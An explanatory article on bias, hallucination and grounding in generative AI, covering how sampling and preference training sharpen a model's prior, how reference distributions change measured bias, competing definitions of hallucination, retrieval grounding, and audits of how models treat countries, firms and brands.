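# Bias, hallucination and grounding in generative AI systems

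## What bias, hallucination and grounding mean

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that have learned the patterns of written language from a very large amount of text. Their answers can show bias, meaning that they lean systematically in one direction, or what researchers call hallucination, meaning that they present something untrue or unsupported as fact. People often confuse these two problems. A common remedy is grounding, in which the designer supplies the system with factual material and ties the answer to it.

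When somebody asks a chatbot where to eat tonight in a part of Boston, it may hallucinate a restaurant that does not exist, or show bias by naming the same few real ones to everybody who asks. Its operator may have grounded its answers by giving it a verified list of local restaurants to choose from.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the draw lands on a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

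P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the answer so far reads "For Italian food, try". The model might give a 30% probability (an illustrative figure) to the first token of a famous trattoria's name and spread most of the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. One of these is "La", which can begin the name of a real restaurant or a made-up one. If the model samples "La", it next computes only what tends to follow "For Italian food, try La". This produces a plausible name whether or not the restaurant exists, because no step in the process looks it up.

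A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely ones. Higher temperatures bring more variety and more risk of error (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*). Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, but they generate those steps in the same way, one token at a time.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant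 by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify.

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it has from training alone, before any evidence in the prompt shifts them. In the example, the restaurants the model names when the prompt contains only the question reflect its prior. The report also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Grounding usually happens in that surrounding software and does not change the model's prior.

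### Bias needs a reference

Statistical bias is a systematic difference between the distribution of a model's outputs and a stated reference distribution. A single output cannot show it. One picture of a female nurse is unremarkable, but Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, had six image generators make 500 portraits of a nurse each, under five different wordings, and all 3,000 showed women. (Many image generators refine random noise into a picture instead of adding token to token, but they too draw one output out of many possible ones.)

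How biased the nurse portraits are depends on the reference used. Women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the labour statistics in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a paper presenting a dataset of AI-generated scenes. The portraits, all of women, are off by 12.7 percentage points from that share and by 50 from an equal split of men and women. The contrast is starker under the measure Nizam and Davis (2026) use in *Who Defines Fairness?*, which adds up the squared differences between each group's observed and reference shares. The portraits score 0.03 against the workforce and 0.50 against the equal split.

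The direction of a bias can also depend on the reference it is measured against. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators. They compared the share of each gender in the images with an even gender split and with US workforce data. Software labelled the gender of each figure, and a human check of 50 images agreed with it on 48.

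| Images | Women in the images | Women in the US occupation | Gap to the workforce | Gap to an equal split | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, six models | 100% | 87.3% | +12.7 points | +50 points | Vandewiele and colleagues |
| Hair stylists, Stable Diffusion XL | 31% | 92% | −61 points | −19 points | Gupta and Brown |
| Social workers, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 55% | 82% | −27 points | +5 points | Gupta and Brown |

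By one standard, the images of social workers include five points too many women, which is within the sampling error for 100 images. By the other, they include far too few. Using the workforce as the standard also requires deciding which jobs a word covers. Gupta and Brown had to decide what "cleaner" refers to, since women are about 29% of American janitors and about 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46% and advise caution with it.

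Someone has to choose the reference, because it can't be determined from data alone. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and an equal split would make them 50.0%. Whether the models overcorrected an old stereotype, and by how much, depends on which of these figures their outputs should match.

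Zheng and colleagues argue that this is a value judgement, since an invented character has no true gender to get wrong. Workforce figures reflect schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, so using them as the target means choosing to reproduce the results of those processes. That choice makes sense for a simulation of the labour market but needs a defence elsewhere. The result of an equal split depends on how one draws the categories, because dividing one group into two raises its members' total share. For stories set in the present-day world, they prefer to match the resident population, and they acknowledge that this assumes every member of the public in question counts equally. One can reject their preference and still accept the point about the burden of proof.

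The choice of target also has a large effect on the measured divergence. In a larger test of race, religion and sexual orientation, replacing population targets with equal shares, while keeping the outputs the same, changed the divergence in each test cell by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Because people may reasonably disagree about which target is right, Nizam and Davis built an image tool that has the user declare a uniform, statistical or self-chosen target, then reports how closely the pictures match it.

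There is no obvious official statistic to use as a baseline for judging whether a chatbot's restaurant recommendations are biased. Recommending every restaurant equally often would send diners to bad ones. Recommending restaurants in proportion to their visits would favour places that are already popular, and doing so in proportion to their online reviews would favour places whose customers like writing reviews. A claim that a chatbot is biased towards certain restaurants is incomplete without a stated baseline, whether one of these or another.

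### Economic bias

Economic bias is a systematic skew that follows wealth, market position, economic doctrine or commercial interest. The phrase covers three rather different things.

One kind of bias is in how a system treats rich and poor people, firms or countries. Higher-income users may get more expensive suggestions, as *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) found for restaurants. This kind of bias also includes favouring firms by market position. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), another audit of restaurant recommendations, cites evidence that language models favour global and chain brands over local ones. It also cites a study in which a language model favoured popular items less than an older type of recommender did, so the direction of this bias is not settled.

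Bias can also mean a consistent lean in economic judgement. If the same user asks whether the city should raise the minimum wage for restaurant staff, the answers may favour one school of economics, however often the question is asked or reworded. A natural way to measure this lean would be to compare the answers with the spread of opinion among economists or among voters, though the two spreads differ.

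The remaining sense of bias is commercial interest, as when a chatbot mentions a restaurant because someone profits from the mention. That might be an advertiser, the company that built the chatbot, or a consultant paid to get clients into AI answers. Bias in this sense is measured against the answer the system would have given without that interest, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### Hallucination: true to the world or true to the source

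A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. The invented trattoria is an example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as guesses made instead of admitting uncertainty, and traces some of them to statistical pressures in pretraining.

A hallucination can violate either of two standards, factuality or faithfulness. An answer is factual if it agrees with the real world, and faithful if it agrees with the source the model received. An answer can meet one standard without meeting the other, and surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classify hallucinations by which one they violate.

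*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. The reverse happened in February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*). The summary was faithful to the words of its source but false about the world, though one could argue that reporting a joke as news is unfaithful to the joke. Similarly, a model asked to pick a restaurant from a list could give a true but unfaithful answer by naming a real restaurant that isn't on the list, or a faithful but false one by naming a listed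 restaurant that closed last month.

Liu and colleagues propose that anybody who speaks of hallucination should specify the reference "world" that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. On the Holmes question, a researcher who studies summaries gives priority to the passage and calls the answer a hallucination, while one who studies general questions gives priority to the real world and doesn't. The scheme is narrower than the common definition in that it counts a claim the source neither supports nor contradicts as unknown, not automatically as a hallucination.

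Other definitions differ more widely. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count logical contradictions as hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, even counts correct answers if the model reached them through faulty reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a narrower definition that counts only confident errors. They treat "I don't know" as an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, and never as a hallucination.

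They also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that two published "hallucination rates" may well measure different things. A related term is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

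### The dispute over the word

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) notes that image-processing papers from 1985 and 1999 used "hallucination" for a false but useful output. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences, so the word wrongly suggests perception and even consciousness. They propose "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive. De Boer and colleagues agree about chatbots but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke, because that software processes a signal from outside.

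The objection to "hallucination" seems right, but the alternative "confabulation" already has incompatible technical senses. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), use it for errors that come and go at random. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model gives the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every rephrasing they try, which is nearly the opposite. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports the objection that "bullshit", another proposed replacement, also borrows from human psychology. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace "hallucination" now, and most of the literature keeps it.

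### Grounding

Grounding means tying a model's answer to supplied factual content, such as documents or a verified database. In its most common form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

The token loop stays the same, but every probability now depends on the supplied material as well as the question and the answer so far. If the prompt includes a list of Boston restaurants, the names on it become much more likely continuations than a name the model pieces together token by token, starting with "La". In the terms of Liu and colleagues, retrieval widens the part of the world that the model can see. It helps most when the answer consists of separate facts that a document can contain, and less when the model has to infer the answer.

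Grounding directly affects faithfulness, but it improves factuality only as far as the source is accurate and current. It does not directly affect bias. A verified list establishes which restaurants exist, but if it contains a hundred names and the user wants ten, the model's prior largely determines which ten it picks, unless the prompt gives a rule for choosing. When Chen and colleagues supplied such lists, the models almost stopped inventing restaurants but still never recommended a large share of the real ones.

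## How training and sampling skew a model's output

A model's preferences among real restaurants build up in stages. Its training text covers some restaurants more than others, and pretraining turns that uneven coverage into a prior. Preference training tends to strengthen whatever was already strong in the prior, and the rule for sampling tokens can strengthen it again. A modest imbalance in the data can therefore become a large one in the answers without any new information about restaurants.

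### What the data contain

Most pretraining data come from the web, where coverage depends on who writes, what they write about and in which language. A restaurant reviewed in ten English-language guides appears more often in the data than one that its regulars praise in Vietnamese, or only in conversation.

This kind of skew is easier to count in images than in text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. About 42% of them looked like men and 35% like women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. White was the largest ethnic group at about 28%, roughly four times the size of the next largest, Black. More than half of the people got no ethnic label because the image gave no clear cue. The labels record appearance and are uncertain,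 since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

The captions matter as well as the number of people pictured from each group. In pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times its usual level, the share of Black people was one and a half times its usual level, and the share of White people was 22% lower than usual.

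Filtering changes the mix further. The LAION-400M team dropped pairs whose caption did not fit the image, then duplicates and low-quality entries. Any such filter shifts the balance if it removes one group's pages more often than another's. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Audits cited by Girrbach and colleagues found more bias in a successor to LAION-400M with two billion pairs.

They also measured how much of the skew carries over to the models. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they took the matching training images that showed only men or only women and calculated the women's share. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each word. A linear fit predicting the women's share in the generated pictures from their share in the training images accounted for about 64% of the variation between words.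 This is a correlation, and the two versions had trained on parts of a larger, related collection, but it suggests that the data is the most likely cause. The rest of the variation could come from indirect associations in the data or from the training process.

### How frequent patterns become strong priors

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so a common pattern becomes a strong prior, which the evidence in a prompt then has to outweigh. Bayes' rule describes the contest:

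odds after reading the prompt = prior odds × strength of the prompt's evidence

If training favours a wrong answer by 50 to 1 and the prompt supports the right one by 10 to 1, the wrong answer still leads by 5 to 1. A neural network may not literally do this calculation, but the example shows how a model can get the answer wrong even with the right evidence in its prompt.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The paper proposes that short distances appear with walking so often in text that "50 metres" affects the answer more than "car wash" does. On 500 everyday choices with a similar trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

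The larger test used 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Given only the two names to choose from, the models chose the wrong one in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. Gemini had the lowest rate, but it had also helped to write the questions. Lack of knowledge explains only some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a low thinking setting erred on 23.9% of the questions, and in 61% of those errors it answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model erred on more than 3.4% of the questions, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

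So models can fail to use facts that they can state, but it is less clear whether frequency is the cause. Hu and colleagues prove that the more frequent association determines the output, but their proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. They could not measure the training frequencies. Using fame as a proxy gives the opposite of the expected result, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They suspect that narrower associations are responsible, such as the link between a person and a particular prize, which seems plausible but is untested.

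### Why preference training sharpens the prior

In preference training, human raters compare answers, and developers use their verdicts to build a reward r(y) that scores any answer y. They then adjust the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, p_ref, which is the model as it stood before this step. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, the training looks for the distribution p that maximises

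Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The two sums combine into one:

−β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum therefore lies where the mismatch disappears:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

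Now suppose that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α log p_ref(y). Here u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's own probability serves as the measure of familiarity, because it is high for text that resembles what the model has read. Substituting this reward gives

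p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so it cancels. Their new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to a power, which is greater than 1 if α is positive. This makes likely answers even more likely relative to unlikely ones. For example, with an exponent of 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. A weaker penalty makes the effect stronger.

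The argument depends on α being positive. The same researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more familiar answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure familiarity. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

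That is good evidence of a bias in the predicted direction, but the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and if clearer writing is more predictable, part of α reflects quality that raters were right to reward.

A model's answers become less diverse during post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* measures how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning at different stages of training Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. The diversity score fell from 22.5% for the pretrained model to 5.3% after preference training.

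Typicality bias can't be the only cause, though. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to draw one of three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The actual frequencies were about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of the calls. They then followed OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every training stage, and measured its distance from the requested distributions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1:

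| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24 |
| After training on example answers | 0.32 |
| After preference training | 0.41 |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 0.44 |

The error grows at every stage, including the one before preference training. It more than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.45, in a Mistral model whose public description mentions no reinforcement learning from human preferences. The example answers can also be skewed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI-written stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

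A loss of variety is not inevitable either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small chat models with survey respondents. For three of the models, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. On programming problems, however, some models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers.

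### Temperature, and a worked example

The temperature setting has the same mathematical effect as the bias in the reward. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 squares them before rescaling, and as T approaches 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

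Suppose a model's prior gives three equally good restaurants probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Preference training has this effect if α equals β, and so does sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If both apply, the exponents multiply, so the original probabilities are raised to the fourth power before rescaling.

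| | Restaurant A | Restaurant B | Restaurant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Exponent 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Exponent 4 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Always the top option | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Out of a hundred users, ten would have heard of restaurant C under the prior, two after one round of sharpening, and probably none after two. Nothing in the calculation makes C a worse restaurant. (The match between the two mechanisms is exact only if each name is a single token, because temperature acts on tokens while preference training acts on whole answers.)

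Raising the temperature often can't reverse the sharpening in practice because the gap between the probabilities is too wide. Jang and colleagues found that, for some of their targets, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. A temperature that high would also make thousands of nonsensical tokens likely.

Image generators have their own sampling settings. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that changing these settings could either increase or reduce bias amplification in an already trained model.

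### Amplification in image generators

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Companies seldom publish that data, so researchers often compare the output with the workforce instead. This comparison combines the gap between the workforce and the data with the gap between the data and the output.

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without mentioning gender. Software evaluated the 965 resulting pictures, and a human check of 140 matched its results on 135. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool.

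| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Balanced | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Female-dominated | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The first row looks like sharpening, but the last doesn't, because sharpening would have pushed the share of men below 17%. (Contreras describes the gap in the last row as too few men, although the percentages show too many.) All three rows shift towards men, most in the balanced jobs. This fits a male default better than a simple exaggeration of stereotypes, and such a default could come from the surplus of men in LAION-400M.

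Individual occupations can deviate much further. Women are 48% of American scientists, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion images. Squaring a 52/48 split gives only 54/46, so sharpening alone can't turn a nearly even split into this gap. Web images labeled "scientist" probably skewed male already. The workforce category is also broad, including both psychologists, about 75% of whom are women, and physicists, about 20% of whom are women.

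Developers' choices visibly affect how skewed a model's output is. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of its pictures of male-dominated jobs and 37.5% of its pictures of female-dominated ones, so its pictures were less stereotyped than the actual workforce. Contreras suspects that Amazon's system rewrites prompts or filters the pictures, but outsiders can't confirm this.

### Training on model-written text

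Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, either because it is on the web or because developers generate it on purpose. Skews in one model's output then carry over into the next model's training data.

When models train on model output, rare material disappears first. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 draws. If it doesn't appear, a model that trains only on those draws has no example of it, and neither will that model's successors. Skobelev and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which repeated training on model output removed rare items at the edges of the original distribution.

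Sharpening speeds this up. If each generation squares the probabilities and the next trains only on the result, restaurant C's share falls from 10% to about 2%, then to under 0.1%, and has practically vanished by the third generation.

The standard reply is that human text doesn't disappear when models start writing, and that mixing it into the training data limits the damage. In the same example, if half of every generation's training data is the original text, C's share of the data can never fall below 5%, half its original share, so later models can still learn it. But a model that squares the probabilities in this mixture would eventually name C in only about 0.4% of its answers, down from the original 10%.

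The variety of the synthetic text also matters. In one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition-style maths problems, another model solved them, and smaller models were trained on the results. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered a four-billion-parameter model's average test score from 40.7% to 34.5%. Training on problems requested in varied batches of five, each problem with a stated probability, raised it to 45.5%. However, the problems requested one at a time slightly helped a smaller model.

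### What the remedies achieve and cost

Reweighting the data means giving under-represented groups or answers more influence in training. It addresses skew at its source. Exactly equal probabilities stay equal whatever exponent they are raised to, but squaring turns a near-balance of 55/45 into about 60/40. The evidence that reweighting would work on web-scale collections is still indirect, as Girrbach and colleagues left experiments with rebalanced data to future work. Reweighting also takes considerable work, because somebody has to choose the target balance and label an enormous collection using categories on which people disagree.

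Developers can also change post-training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers among the preferred examples, or give unusual answers more weight. Other methods reward diversity directly, according to *String Seed of Thought* (2025). These methods address the sharpening where it arises, but only someone who can retrain the model can use them.

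A narrower option is to fine-tune a model on real answers from the population it should represent. When Skobelev and colleagues did this with enough survey data, all four of their models came close to the human level of variety. On the programming task, fine-tuning also corrected the models whose answers had been too varied. But fine-tuning requires many real answers, which is a drawback if the model was meant to avoid the need to collect them.

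Diverse sampling varies the request without changing the model. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play survey respondents with different backgrounds, and compared its answers with those of real Americans. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions cut the error by 21% at no extra cost. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in several languages widens the range of its answers and the cultures they cover. However, more varied answers are not necessarily more accurate, since they may not match any population.

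Asking the model for the distribution works better than having it role-play individual respondents. In the survey test, role-playing gave an error of 0.46 on the 0-to-1 scale, while a single request for the percentages gave 0.22. However, requesting percentages doesn't produce individual respondents, which some simulations need.

Verbalized sampling applies the same idea to open-ended requests by having the user ask for several answers, say five, with their probabilities. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only two states in total. With verbalized sampling, "California" came up five times in 100 answers, which covered 20 states. Across 40 such questions and a range of models, the share of valid answers that appeared rose from 10% to 67%, with little loss of precision. The method takes more tokens and time than asking for a single answer,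 and weaker models sometimes write worse when they have to produce several answers and probabilities at once.

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary, since a plain request for a list reached 64% in the same test. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two approaches on simple questions with up to 100 answers. Requesting probabilities as well as all the answers raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

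A plain list and a list with stated probabilities recover different distributions. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for all possible answers to the state question, the plain list gave each of the 50 states equal weight. The probabilities the model stated were much closer to how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of English web pages. Verbalized sampling can therefore undo much of the sharpening but still reproduce the skew of the data. For the three restaurants, it would bring C back to roughly its original 10%, while a plain list would give each restaurant a third.

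## How models treat rich and poor countries, firms and people

A model trained on far more text about Sweden than about Algeria may judge the two countries differently even when it is given the same evidence about both. The same can happen with a famous company and an obscure one, or with job applicants from different social classes. A fair test has to hold the evidence constant, because Sweden and Algeria really do differ, and comparing a model's general assessments of them can't separate those differences from bias.

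### Changing only the name

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the largest test of this kind to date in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with an X in place of the name of a country, company or politician. In one sentence, country X circulates an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The model being tested has to label the country's action "Credible" or "Not Credible". The correct label is "Not Credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria, so a model that changes its label when the name changes is relying partly on the name.

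Every label has a weight, which is higher for more favourable labels. Here "Credible" counts 2 and "Not Credible" counts 1. The raw score is the weight the model is expected to give:

s(name, sentence) = Σ weight(label) × P(label | sentence with that name)

Suppose a model gives "Credible" a probability of 10% for Sweden and 4% for Algeria (illustrative figures). Sweden's raw score is then 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 1.10, and Algeria's is 1.04. The next step compares each name with all the others in the same sentence:

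bias(name, sentence) = (s − mean of s over all names) / standard deviation of s over all names

If the mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation 0.02, Sweden scores +2 and Algeria −1. A country's overall score is its average over sentences and tasks. In this example the model would choose "Not Credible" for both countries, so a score far from zero doesn't mean that the model gets the label wrong.

The researchers tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the names of 228 countries and territories, 1,200 companies and 984 politicians. They used four tasks for each type of name, three languages and four prompt wordings, which produced 1.9 billion data points. These are not all independent, so the significance tests count each country or company once. The researchers also checked the machine-written sentences against real news reports, tweets and fact-checks. Bias scores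 from the machine-written and real texts correlated at 0.57 to 0.98, mostly above 0.8.

### Countries

Western industrialised countries scored 0.277 on average, while the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) scored −0.053. Sweden scored highest at +0.62, followed by Denmark, Norway and Switzerland. North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) scored lowest.

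Wealth doesn't explain all the differences in how models treat countries. When judging how serious a breach of international law was, the models were harsher on the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and more lenient towards Ukraine and Taiwan. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models associate prominence and military activity with breaking the law.

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked a model for its opinions directly. Between March and May 2025 they sent GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They made 311 kinds of comparison between countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods, on subjects from political stability to bread. They told the model to pick one place and write nothing else, and asked about each pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose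 it both times and lost one if the model chose it neither time, so a country's score could range from −196 to 196.

When asked where people are smarter, the model put every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the bottom one, with Chad last. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it rated people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. Some poorer countries ranked high where they have a famous tradition. Iran came first for poetry, and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music. The researchers based their interpretation on maps and rankings, and have not yet measured how closely the rankings follow income.

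Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference that it would not express unprompted. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on insulting questions such as who is uglier or more stupid. The choices did not fit a single ranking, since the model could prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. When the researchers asked the ordinary ChatGPT an open question about the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria. The countries it listed were still all rich and mostly Western, but most published rankings of living standards would produce a similar list.

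OpenAI made the same objection in the Axios news article *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), where a spokesperson said that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people use ChatGPT or how current models behave. This is a fair criticism of the rankings as a guide to what users see, but a less convincing explanation of why the forced choices lean so consistently towards the same places.

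### Firms and brands

In the name-swapping test, the gap between Western firms and firms from the Global South was about a fifth of the gap between the two groups of countries. Western firms averaged 0.045 and Global South firms −0.023. Google scored highest (+0.82) and Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, lowest (−0.59).

The direction of the bias again depended on the question. The models associated European firms with good products but also with more serious violations of regulations. They rated African firms lower on quality but also as less likely to break the rules. Elbouanani and colleagues think the models may conflate visibility with scrutiny. This seems plausible, because newspapers report both the products and the court cases of large Western firms.

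Customers are more likely to ask a chatbot what to buy than to have it classify sentences. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbots recommend, using 2,070 open questions on ten topics. The questions imitated nine types of customer, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. In March 2025 the researchers asked the questions in English, from Sweden, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and extracted the first five recommendations from each answer.

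The models kept returning to the same names. Tesla appeared in the top five in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars, whatever the type of customer. The table shows how many American recommendations each model made for every European one, converted from the average log ratios in the paper:

| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
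| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Universities | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

DeepSeek usually leaned less towards the United States than the two American models did, except on universities, where it leaned more. For smartphones, however, none of the three models favoured American brands over Asian ones, and all three favoured Samsung most.

Whether these ratios are too high depends on what they are compared with. The ten best-selling running shoe brands include four American and three European ones, a ratio of 1.3, so a ratio between 3 and 5 does look skewed. The top ten of the QS university ranking contains five European universities and four American ones, which makes the models' preference for American ones look extreme, though QS is only one ranking. The comparison for weekend trips is weaker. Rienecker and colleagues compare the models' choices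 with the cities that attract the most international travellers, eight of which are in Asia. But people planning a weekend away usually want somewhere nearby, and if a model assumes that a question in English comes from an American, there is some reason for it to suggest Asheville, North Carolina. The mistake would then be the assumption about the user, which is still a bias when the user is in Sweden.

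### Model size, training and language

Making models larger did not remove the bias in the name-swapping test. Larger models had an average absolute score of 0.105, against 0.076 for smaller ones. Models with instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had less bias than models with pretraining only, 0.346 against 0.432. (The levels differ so much between these two comparisons that only the numbers within each pair are comparable.)

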